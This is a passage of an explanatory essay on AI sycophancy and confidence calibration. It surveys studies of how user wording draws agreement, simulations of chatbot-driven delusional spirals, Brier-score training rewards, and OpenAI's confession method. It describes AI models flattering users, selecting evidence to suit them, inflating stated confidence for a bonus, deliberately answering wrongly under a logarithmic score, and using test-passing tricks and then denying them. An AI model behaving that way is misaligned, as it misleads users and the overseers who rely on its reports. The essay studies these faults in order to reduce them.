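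The assistant has to guess what the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models state their assumptions about people who asked for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers.

The researchers then asked some people what kind of support they would expect when putting such questions to an AI, and asked others what the writers wanted from another person. For 50 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, 54% chose comfort over information when the questions went to an AI, and 68% did when they went to another person. For questions that implicitly sought reassurance, the shares were 58% and 94%. The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores seem to reflect an assumption that users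 want the same things from an AI as from another person.

The evidence for this mismatch is imperfect because it compares two different kinds of quantity, a score of 0.72 and 54% of answers. The two groups also answered different questions, since one imagined asking for help themselves and the other judged what someone else was seeking. Even on these figures, more than half of people expected comfort from the AI, so a model that never offered it would disappoint many of them.

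Cheng, Sieh and colleagues also altered these assumptions directly, by adjusting the internal activity of two Llama models while the models wrote replies. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made the replies less validating. But strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made them less direct, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The researchers suggest that a model offers fewer opinions when it is being more objective. A user who asks for an objective view might therefore get more hedging instead of more criticism, although the researchers did not test such typed requests.

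### Keeping one's opinion from the assistant

The tenant can avoid revealing which answer she hopes for, rather than having to convince the assistant that she wants the truth. If the assistant doesn't know her preference, it can't adjust its answer to please her. For the same reason, the analyst in Prendergast's firm reported his own research when he didn't know his boss's hunch.

Suppose the sycophantic assistant and the stricter one can both detect 90% of false claims about the law. The sycophantic one withholds more than half of its objections when the tenant reveals that she believes the claim. If she instead asks, "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?", she doesn't reveal her belief. The likelihood ratio of an answer that matches her belief then rises from 1.6 to 9.8, the same as the stricter assistant's.

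*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much a user's wording affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, and medical and mental health, along with statements making the same claims, and sent both to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. Beliefs stated in the first person also produced more sycophancy than the same beliefs attributed to "the user".

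The researchers then tried turning statements into questions automatically. The best method used one model to rewrite the user's statement as a question and another to answer it, so the answering model never saw how sure she was. Asking a single model to do both steps also helped. Both methods worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The questions had no agreed answers, though, so the study could measure how far the replies catered to the user but not whether hiding her view made them more accurate.

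Parikh's study of 106 models complicates the finding that more confident users get more agreement. It compared "Luna is the better choice, right?" with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" On average, the models agreed with the hesitant version 27 percentage points more often, and only three of them did not agree with it more. Compared with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", adding "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in only eight. Newer models tended to resist "right?" more.

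All the models that significantly resisted "right?" agreed at least as often when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" as when she expressed no preference. Parikh concludes that they were responding to a particular way of asking, not to the user's evident wish for agreement. So even a newer model that resists one kind of leading question may give in to another.

Even a neutral question can invite agreement. When the user asked "Should I go with Luna?", the models said yes 71% of the time, averaged over both options in each decision. They would therefore have said yes to both options at least 42% of the time. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since both names may be good enough, but such a "yes" doesn't help the user choose. When the question mentioned both cat names and asked whether one was better, the models agreed only 31% of the time. An open question such as the tenant's avoids the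 problem because it gives the assistant no claim to approve.

The woman who argued with her sister can hardly describe the argument without revealing which side she is on, but she can start a new conversation and tell the story as her sister would. Naveed and Fain ran this kind of test on 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The uninstructed version of GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs, compared with 63% for the strongly sycophantic version and 19% for the objective one. If the model would agree with both sisters, its agreement is not evidence about who was right.

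### A hundred rounds of agreement

It is hard to hide an opinion throughout a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, simulates a user who reveals her opinion in every message. The assistant replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In the paper's example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts out 50% sure that they are safe. In each round, she says that they are safe or that they are dangerous, with a probability equal to her belief in that view, so if she is 70% sure that they are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The assistant then sees two facts, such as headlines from that day's news. Each fact points toward safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. The assistant replies either impartially,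 by reporting one of the two facts at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the view she has just stated. The share of sycophantic replies is π.

A fact from an impartial assistant multiplies a user's odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) in favor of the view it supports. A naive user believes that every reply is impartial, so she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more facts for that view than against it. Those 12 extra facts multiply her odds by 1.5¹², or about 130, and 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted how many reached that point.

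If every reply is impartial, the facts favor the truth by three to two, and her chance of a spiral is below 1%. When the assistant can make up facts, the chance rises with π and reaches one half at π = 1. At that point the replies contain no information about vaccines, so she becomes certain of one view or the other depending on what she happened to say early on. The researchers also simulated an assistant that invented facts at random instead of matching them to her opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every level, so the harm comes partly from a loop in which her opinion shapes the evidence, which then strengthens her opinion.

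An assistant that reports only true facts still causes spirals in the naive user, though fewer. It sees two facts in each round and needs only one that supports her view. Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward safety, so both do 36% of the time, and at least one supports her the other 64%. Once she leans toward the false view, most of the facts she hears will favor it, even though they are all true.

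The table shows how often different assistants support the view a user has stated. The last column gives the weight she should put on this support if she knows which assistant she has.

| Assistant | Supports a true view | Supports a false view | Likelihood ratio of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Fabricating, sycophantic in a third of replies | 73% | 60% | 1.2 |
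| Fabricating, sycophantic in every reply | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Truthful but selective in every reply | 84% | 64% | 1.3 |

Chandra and colleagues next consider an informed user, who understands how both kinds of reply work but doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and revises her beliefs about π and about vaccines together. Her only clue to π is the pattern of the assistant's replies.

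Moderate sycophancy can fool her because it resembles honest confirmation. An assistant that fabricates support in a third of its replies backs a false view 60% of the time, as often as an impartial assistant backs a true one. If she keeps stating the false view, she can't tell from the rate of support whether she is right or the assistant is flattering her. An assistant that fabricates support in every reply never contradicts her. An impartial one soon would, so she works out that the evidence is worthless and her confidence stays near 50%. In the simulations, the fabricating assistant caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upward, the rate of spirals fell.

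The user could test whether the assistant agrees with whatever she says by stating the opposite view and seeing if it supports that too. While she is undecided, she does this about half the time without meaning to. She does it less often as she becomes surer, and at 99% confidence she states the opposite view in only one of every 100 messages.

The truthful but selective assistant is harder to detect. Even when it is sycophantic in every reply, it supports a false view only 64% of the time, close to the 60% the informed user would expect from an impartial assistant if she were right. Chandra and colleagues found that it misled her more often than the fabricating assistant did, and suggest this is because selection leaves fainter statistical traces. Checking its facts one by one wouldn't help her much, because they are all true and it misleads her by leaving others out.

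The informed user is still much safer than the naive one. A Bayesian who starts from even odds and whose assumptions are correct will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 in 99 cases, averaged over the values of π she considered equally likely. This limit does not apply to the naive user, because she is wrong about the assistant. The paper's title is therefore more alarming than its results for the informed user, although Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk would affect many people if a billion used chatbots.

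### Users with other sources

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the assistant. A naive user might also read independent facts, meaning ones the assistant didn't choose. If each fact moves her one step toward the view it supports, an independent fact moves her 0.2 steps toward the truth on average, because 60% support the truth and 40% support the false view. If she states the false view, the fully selective assistant moves her 0.28 steps away from the truth in each round, so two independent facts per round would outweigh it. An assistant that fabricated facts and always agreed with her would move her a full step per round, and outweighing it would take more than five independent facts. On many questions, a single outside source is enough, as the text of the law is for the tenant.

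Real assistants also volunteer arguments against the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an assistant for about three minutes on some decisions and made the others without one. The assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favored the user's leaning.

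Even so, the conversations moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. They also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the assistant would drive people further apart. A more sycophantic version brought people together less but did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the replies containing enough useful information to outweigh the bias. Participants could judge an argument on its merits, but they could not have assessed a bare "you're right". The results of a three-minute conversation about a tax bill may not apply to weeks spent discussing a cherished theory.

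The results were worse when people depended on the assistant for all their evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. They guessed, saw another sequence from the assistant and guessed again, for three rounds. If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", an assistant instructed to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong one. Only 8.4% of the people who used this assistant found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 in its default state.

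Instructing the assistant to show sequences that contradicted the guess raised the figure to 14.1%. The figure was highest, at 29.5%, with random even sequences unrelated to the guess. This is the kind of evidence people would get if they kept their guesses to themselves.

Records of actual spirals suggest that the simulation leaves something out. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Using a language model to label the messages, they found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' replies. These labels do not measure π, but an informed Bayesian should easily have noticed flattery this frequent. The study covers only people who reported harm, so it can't show how often such flattery leads to delusion.

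Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. They may have reasoned less well than the simulated user, but they may also have wanted something besides evidence. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations tended to go on much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company may continue even after she begins to doubt what it tells her.

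## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

A user who can't hide her opinion and has no other source must depend on what the assistant tells her about its own reliability. Suppose the tenant's assistant says it is 90% sure of the deadline. That number helps her only if the assistant tends to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Whether it does depends partly on whether its training compared stated confidence with outcomes.

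### What correctness-only reward leaves untrained

Suppose a model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being correct then has an expected reward of 0.05, so the model does better to guess than to abstain. This is true whether it calls the guess "5%" or "certain", because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They did not ask the model to state its confidence during training. Afterward, they added the start of a sentence about confidence to the model's output and had the model complete it with a number from 0 to 100.

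Nearly all the model's stated confidences were 90% or higher, and their AUROC was 0.50. This is babbling in the cheap-talk sense, because the stated confidence did not depend on whether the answer was right. The model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% every time.

The average probability the model assigned to the words of each answer did carry some information about which answers were right. Used as the confidence score, it gave an AUROC of 0.72. Nothing in the model's training had tied its stated confidence to that information.

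The model's AUROC was only 0.54 before correctness-only training, so its stated confidence carried little information to lose. Because the reward ignores stated confidence, such training can make that confidence more or less informative. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the training raised a different small model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79 on very hard mathematics problems. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.45 in one model and rose from 0.51 to 0.66 in another.

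### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

Let *p* be the true chance that an answer is right and *q* the confidence the model states. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule from weather forecasting, penalizes the model by the squared gap between *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

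The model can't change the last term by choosing a different *q*. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap between *q* and the outcome, the expected penalty would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), a straight line in *q*. The model would then do best to claim 100% when *p* is 60%, and 0% when *p* is 40%.

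Damani and colleagues added the Brier penalty to the ordinary reward for correctness and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that number and the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81.

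| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward when *p* = 0.9 | Expected reward when *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Claiming 0.9 instead of 0.5 improves the model's score by 0.24 when it is right and worsens it by 0.56 when it is wrong. The higher claim therefore scores better on average only when *p* is above 0.7.

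An honest model's expected reward is *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not create this incentive. An honest model's expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model could avoid every penalty by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

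### Why the score must be bounded

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't make every proper scoring rule score right answers above wrong ones. At stated confidence *q*, the logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). It too rewards honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. A model that states 1% and turns out to be right earns 1 but is penalized 4.6, so it scores lower than if it had been wrong.

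The logarithmic score can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. An honest model with confidence *p* in its answer has an expected reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is negative for any *p* between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly zero, so a model that was 60% sure of an answer would do better to give a wrong one.

Damani and colleagues proved that, in general, at any stated confidence *q*, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right. With the Brier score, this difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is never more than 1. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough.

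They also tested this in a toy task where a model saw up to five random draws from five options, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier score, so the bad incentive evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to exploit it.

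### The experiment on HotpotQA

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. It had to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with its answer, and state a confidence between 0 and 1.

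The table compares this model with three alternatives: the original model, the model trained on correctness alone, and the correctness-trained model paired with a separate classifier. The classifier is another model of the same size, trained to predict which of the correctness-trained model's answers are right. The other tasks are six sets of questions on trivia, science, common sense and mathematics that were not used in training.

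| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

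On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Discrimination improved less. The AUROC was 0.69, which means a right answer still gets lower confidence than a wrong one in roughly three out of ten comparisons.

On the other tasks, the calibration error was 0.21, so a new user who took the stated confidence levels at face value would still misjudge many answers badly. The AUROC, however, was almost as high as on HotpotQA. The model's ability to rank its answers carried over to new subjects better than its calibration did.

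A model can also have a low calibration error by coincidence. The correctness-only model's stated confidence was 85% to 100% on every kind of question. It was right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it looked well calibrated there, even though its confidence was no more informative than on other questions.

Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than the reward did. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyze its possible errors before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's.

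The results were weaker in some other settings. When trained on mathematics instead, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. For two other models trained on HotpotQA, AUROC on HotpotQA questions reached only 0.58.

### A bonus for being believed

The Brier score rewards honesty only if nothing else in training rewards a particular number. Reward models that prefer confident answers would break this condition, as would a fee for every task that a user delegates. Suppose the developer's total reward includes an extra β times the stated confidence. The part of the expected reward that depends on *q* is then

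−(*q* − *p*)² + β*q*

Its slope is −2(*q* − *p*) + β, which is zero when *q* = *p* + β/2, so the assistant does best by adding β/2 to every report. With β = 0.24, it adds 12 points, as the models did in Crawford and Sobel's game when *b* was 0.12.

A tenant who knows β can subtract β/2 from the assistant's reported confidence, except where the inflated report reaches 100%. With β = 0.4, the assistant reports 100% for every answer with at least an 80% chance of being right. If she needs at least an 80% chance, she can still rely on the "100%" answers and look up the rest. But if she would lose nineteen hours to a mistake instead of four, she needs a 95% chance, and she can't tell those answers from the ones at 80%.

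A developer could easily miss the bonus. Below the cap, the assistant's best expected reward becomes (*p* + β/2)², which still increases with *p*, so it has as much reason as before to choose the answer most likely to be right. Its reports stay in the same order, apart from the ties at 100%. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem and AUROC might barely change, but the calibration error would reveal it.

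In practice, an assistant might receive a bonus when the user relies on its answer. Suppose the tenant believes the assistant's numbers and relies on any answer reported at 80% or above, and the assistant gains 0.04 points each time she does. Raising a report from *p* to 0.8 lowers its expected score by (0.8 − *p*)², which is less than 0.04 for any *p* above 0.6. It will therefore report 80% whenever its true chance of being right is between 60% and 80%. Even this small bonus leads the assistant to overstate its confidence in answers the tenant would otherwise not rely on.

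Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied forecasters with this kind of interest. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain even if she pays him by a proper scoring rule. Boutilier's solution is to set the payment so that it and the forecaster's own benefit from the decision add up to a proper score. In the tenant's case, the developer would subtract 0.04 whenever the stated confidence was high enough for her to rely on it.

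This works only if the developer knows the size of the interest. If the bonus were actually 0.05, a deduction of 0.04 would leave 0.01, and the assistant would still raise every answer between 70% and 80% to 80%. Boutilier showed that limiting the uncertainty about a forecaster's interest also limits how far the forecaster will misreport. The limit is tighter if the score penalizes errors more steeply, and the score needs to be steeper only near the points where the decision changes. Multiplying the Brier penalty by four, for example, would narrow the affected range to between 75% and 80%.

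Earlier work by Othman and Sandholm (2010) assumed a forecaster with no stake in the decision. Boutilier says they address a different problem, that the decision maker sees an outcome only for the option she chooses. A developer that scored its assistant on users' experience would also face this problem, because it might never learn whether an answer was right if the user had not relied on it.

### Accurate claims that stay vague

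A penalty can also apply to a whole class of claims instead of each answer. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study a platform that makes forecasts with a secret algorithm and is penalized when its claims don't match the facts. In their example, the property website Redfin labeled homes "hot" to indicate at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 such homes around Chicago in 2018 and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

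In Kartik's model, a liar's penalty depends on the distance between its claim and the truth in each case. The platform in Guo and Shmaya's model incurs a penalty only if a claim is wrong on average across the cases where it makes that claim. The platform can therefore avoid the penalty without revealing everything it knows.

The assistant in the earlier example is right on 300 of 1,000 hard questions, and the tenant relies on an answer only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right. The assistant could say "50%" for all 300 right answers and 300 of the wrong ones, and "0%" for the other 400. Both figures would be accurate, since half of the first group and none of the second are right. The assistant has an incentive to say "50%" for one more wrong answer, because the tenant might rely on that one too. But this would imply that 300.5 of the 601 answers were right, half an answer more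 than the actual 300.

Let λ be the penalty for a discrepancy of one whole answer, on a scale where the assistant gains 1 for each answer the tenant relies on. The extra "50%" then carries a penalty of λ/2. If λ is at least 2, the assistant has no reason to add it, and the tenant can rely on all 600. If λ is 1, the arrangement holds only if she relies on half of the "50%" answers, which she is willing to do because she is indifferent about each one. If λ is zero, the claim is cheap talk and she relies on none. Guo and Shmaya conclude that the penalty for miscalibration measures the sender's power to commit.

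They also find that a sender with a low cost may do best with more extreme claims, because misusing them creates a larger discrepancy. They suggest this is one reason Airbnb requires its "superhosts" to cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. With a standard this strict, a guest whose host cancels has good reason to doubt the label if the host also recently cancelled on another guest, which makes the label more credible.

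Even with a high λ, the tenant gains nothing from these claims, just as she gained nothing when the developer fixed the rule in advance. The Brier score is stricter. It gives the assistant a penalty of 0.25 for every answer marked "50%", or 150 in total for the 600, and the assistant could avoid the whole penalty by saying "100%" for the right answers and "0%" for the wrong ones. A developer that only audits whether "90%" answers are right 90% of the time is imposing Guo and Shmaya's kind of penalty. It would get calibrated numbers, but they might be no more informative than an overall average.

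### Later versions of the method

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward as RLCR by starting from users' decisions. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least *t*. The reward can be 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 and a right one gains 1, the same ratio as the tenant's four lost hours to one saved. The model then maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is at least 80%.

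The researchers first tried telling the model the threshold in each prompt, but the model refused about as often at every threshold. They then had it state a confidence, withheld the answer if the confidence was below *t*, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result equals 1 for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. We can therefore see the Brier score as the average usefulness of a stated confidence to users with different needs.

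Rewarding "I don't know" at a single threshold teaches a model less than scoring its stated confidence does. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being correct is above one half. When they asked this model for a numerical confidence, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61 and its calibration error was 0.31.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about four billion parameters, on mathematics problems. On 100 harder problems, its AUROC was 0.90 when trained with the Brier reward and 0.79 when rewarded only for correctness. GPT-5, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.71 when asked for its confidence, although it solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved only 40%. Distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is evidently a separate skill from solving the problems, and a small model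 can learn it.

The skill carried over less well to short factual questions, and the small model answered only 6% of them correctly. On these questions, the training raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues point out that some much larger models had similar calibration errors, but a user who believed the small model's stated confidence would still have been badly misled.

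They also trained models to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although the training data showed only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the step confidences to get an overall figure masked overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though the confidence in each step is fairly high. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall figure worked better for judging the steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.74. Accurate step confidences matter for long replies, where the user needs to know which part to check.

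*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), applies the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Before a model writes its confidence as a number, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. The method trains the model to reduce the average squared error across these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error over five sets of questions fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

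Lee and Lee ask the model to state its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer. They add a penalty for any gap between the two if the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. The combined reward is no longer a proper score for the answer, because a model can reduce the extra penalties by understating its confidence in the answer. For example, if both penalties had a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to report about 63%.

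That downward push may be useful for a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions. On tasks outside its training, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with Lee and Lee's method, but an AUROC of 0.54 with both. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy with Lee and Lee's method, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stronger Qwen3-8B improved slightly on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.66 under RLCR.

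Their results also depend heavily on the starting model. A version of Wu and colleagues' method that combines confidence from several steps had an AUROC of only 0.50 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.71 with Qwen3-8B.

### Missing answer keys and missing numbers

All of these methods need a person or program to mark each answer right or wrong. This is possible for mathematics and trivia, but often not for a question such as "Should I take this to court?" Even where an answer key exists, the model learns to state the chance that the grader will mark its answer right. If the grader wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, a model that was certain of its answer would do best to say "90%". If the graders were people who couldn't check the answer, an honest number would be the model's estimate of how likely they were to approve it.

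Some questions have several good answers, or give too little information to settle on one. The tenant's question is an example if she doesn't say where she lives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, and applied the Brier penalty to each. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might answer tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Its lists covered more of the correct diagnoses than repeated answers from a single-answer RLCR model, but its first answer was right less often (43% of the time, compared with 55%). The method still needs an answer key, though the key can now contain more than one answer.

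It is also unclear how well the training would carry over to ordinary conversation. These experiments mostly use self-contained questions and require a number in a fixed format. The tenant doesn't ask for a number, and she has already told the assistant what she believes. A model might give honest percentages when asked for them and still write "The deadline is thirty days" with no sign of doubt.

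Words are harder to score than numbers because they have no agreed probabilities. A developer could assign them, say 95% for "I'm sure", 75% for "probably" and 40% for "I'm not certain", and apply the Brier score to those figures. The model would then score best by choosing the phrase whose figure was nearest to its true chance of being right. Li and colleagues proved this for any evenly spaced set of levels. The model would say "I'm sure" from 85% up and "I'm not certain" below 57.5%. The phrases are vague because there are so few of them, and they would stay vague even if the assistant and the tenant had identical interests. The tenant would also have to know the developer's figures. If she took "I'm sure" to mean 99%, even a perfectly trained model would mislead her.

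Li and colleagues took a model trained to state its confidence as a percentage and had it answer "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The AUROC fell only slightly, so the model's stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. The researchers could not measure calibration because nobody had defined what probability each word stood for.

### A score for agreement

The same approach could apply to "You're right". The developer would need users' claims already marked true or false, and the assistant would state the probability that each claim was true. The score for each claim would be the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false.

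In the tenant's example, 600 of the 1,000 claims are true. We can score the assistants by treating a plain "You're right" as 100% confidence in a claim and an objection as 0%. The sycophantic assistant objects to 12 true claims and agrees with 240 false ones, for an average penalty of 0.252. The stricter assistant objects to 12 true claims and agrees with 40 false ones, for an average of 0.052. A model that answered "60% likely" to every claim would have an average penalty of 0.24, slightly better than the sycophantic assistant's, even though its answers would not help the tenant tell which claims are true.

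The collection would also need enough false claims of the kind users really make. If 95% of the claims were true, an assistant that always agreed would have a penalty of only 0.05, about the same as the stricter assistant in the example above. The developer should vary whether the user sounds sure of each claim or doubts it. An assistant that raised its probability because the user sounded certain would then get a larger penalty, unless certain users really were right more often. In that case, the assistant would get the best expected result under a proper score by taking their certainty into account only as far as the evidence justified.

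A separate reward for pleasing the user would distort this score in the same way as a reward for confidence. If the developer also added β times the stated probability that the user was right to the reward, the assistant would again add β/2 to its estimate when stating that probability. Many of the questions on which people most want agreement, such as whether a woman was right to be angry with her sister, have no outcome to compare the stated probability with.

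## A separate reward for admitting faults

A developer can ask whether a model followed its instructions even without an answer key. Suppose the tenant tells her assistant to check the current statute, but it answers from memory in words that suggest it looked the law up. She would want to know that it hadn't, but raters would like the answer less if it said so.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reveal such faults. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer met each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

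OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used the confession step 25% of the time during training.

### What separating the rewards changes

Suppose that admitting "I didn't check the statute" lowers the score of the assistant's answer to the tenant by 0.4 and adds 0.3 for honesty. If a single reward combines both, the admission lowers the total by 0.1, so training discourages it. If the assistant makes the admission in a separately rewarded confession, the answer keeps its score and the confession receives the 0.3.

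The assistant's interest gap came from rewards for making its answer look good. A confession is not rewarded for making the answer look good, so the gap is smaller for confessions. It would disappear if the judge could always tell a true confession from a false one. Because the judge can't always do this, the assistant still has an incentive to confess whatever the judge will accept.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why the model might not learn to fool this judge too. On a hard programming task, an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so the trick earns more reward on average. Suppose that denying the trick in the confession would also succeed half the time. Admitting it is much easier than solving the original problem, because the model only has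 to show how the trick worked. Admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time.

For example, if the judge accepts 90% of true admissions, a model that has used the trick has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for admitting it and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for denying it. If the developer cancelled the answer's reward after every admission, the expected reward for admitting it would fall to 0.9, below the 1.0 for denying it.

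Let *d* be the chance that the judge detects a fault the model has denied, and *m* the chance that it mistakenly rejects a true admission. Honesty earns the model more reward on average when *d* is greater than *m*, which is the same condition stated in terms of the judge's errors. In the example, *d* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1.

### A judge that couldn't count

The researchers tested the argument with a judge they knew was bad at counting. They asked the model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The same judge scored both the answers and the confessions.

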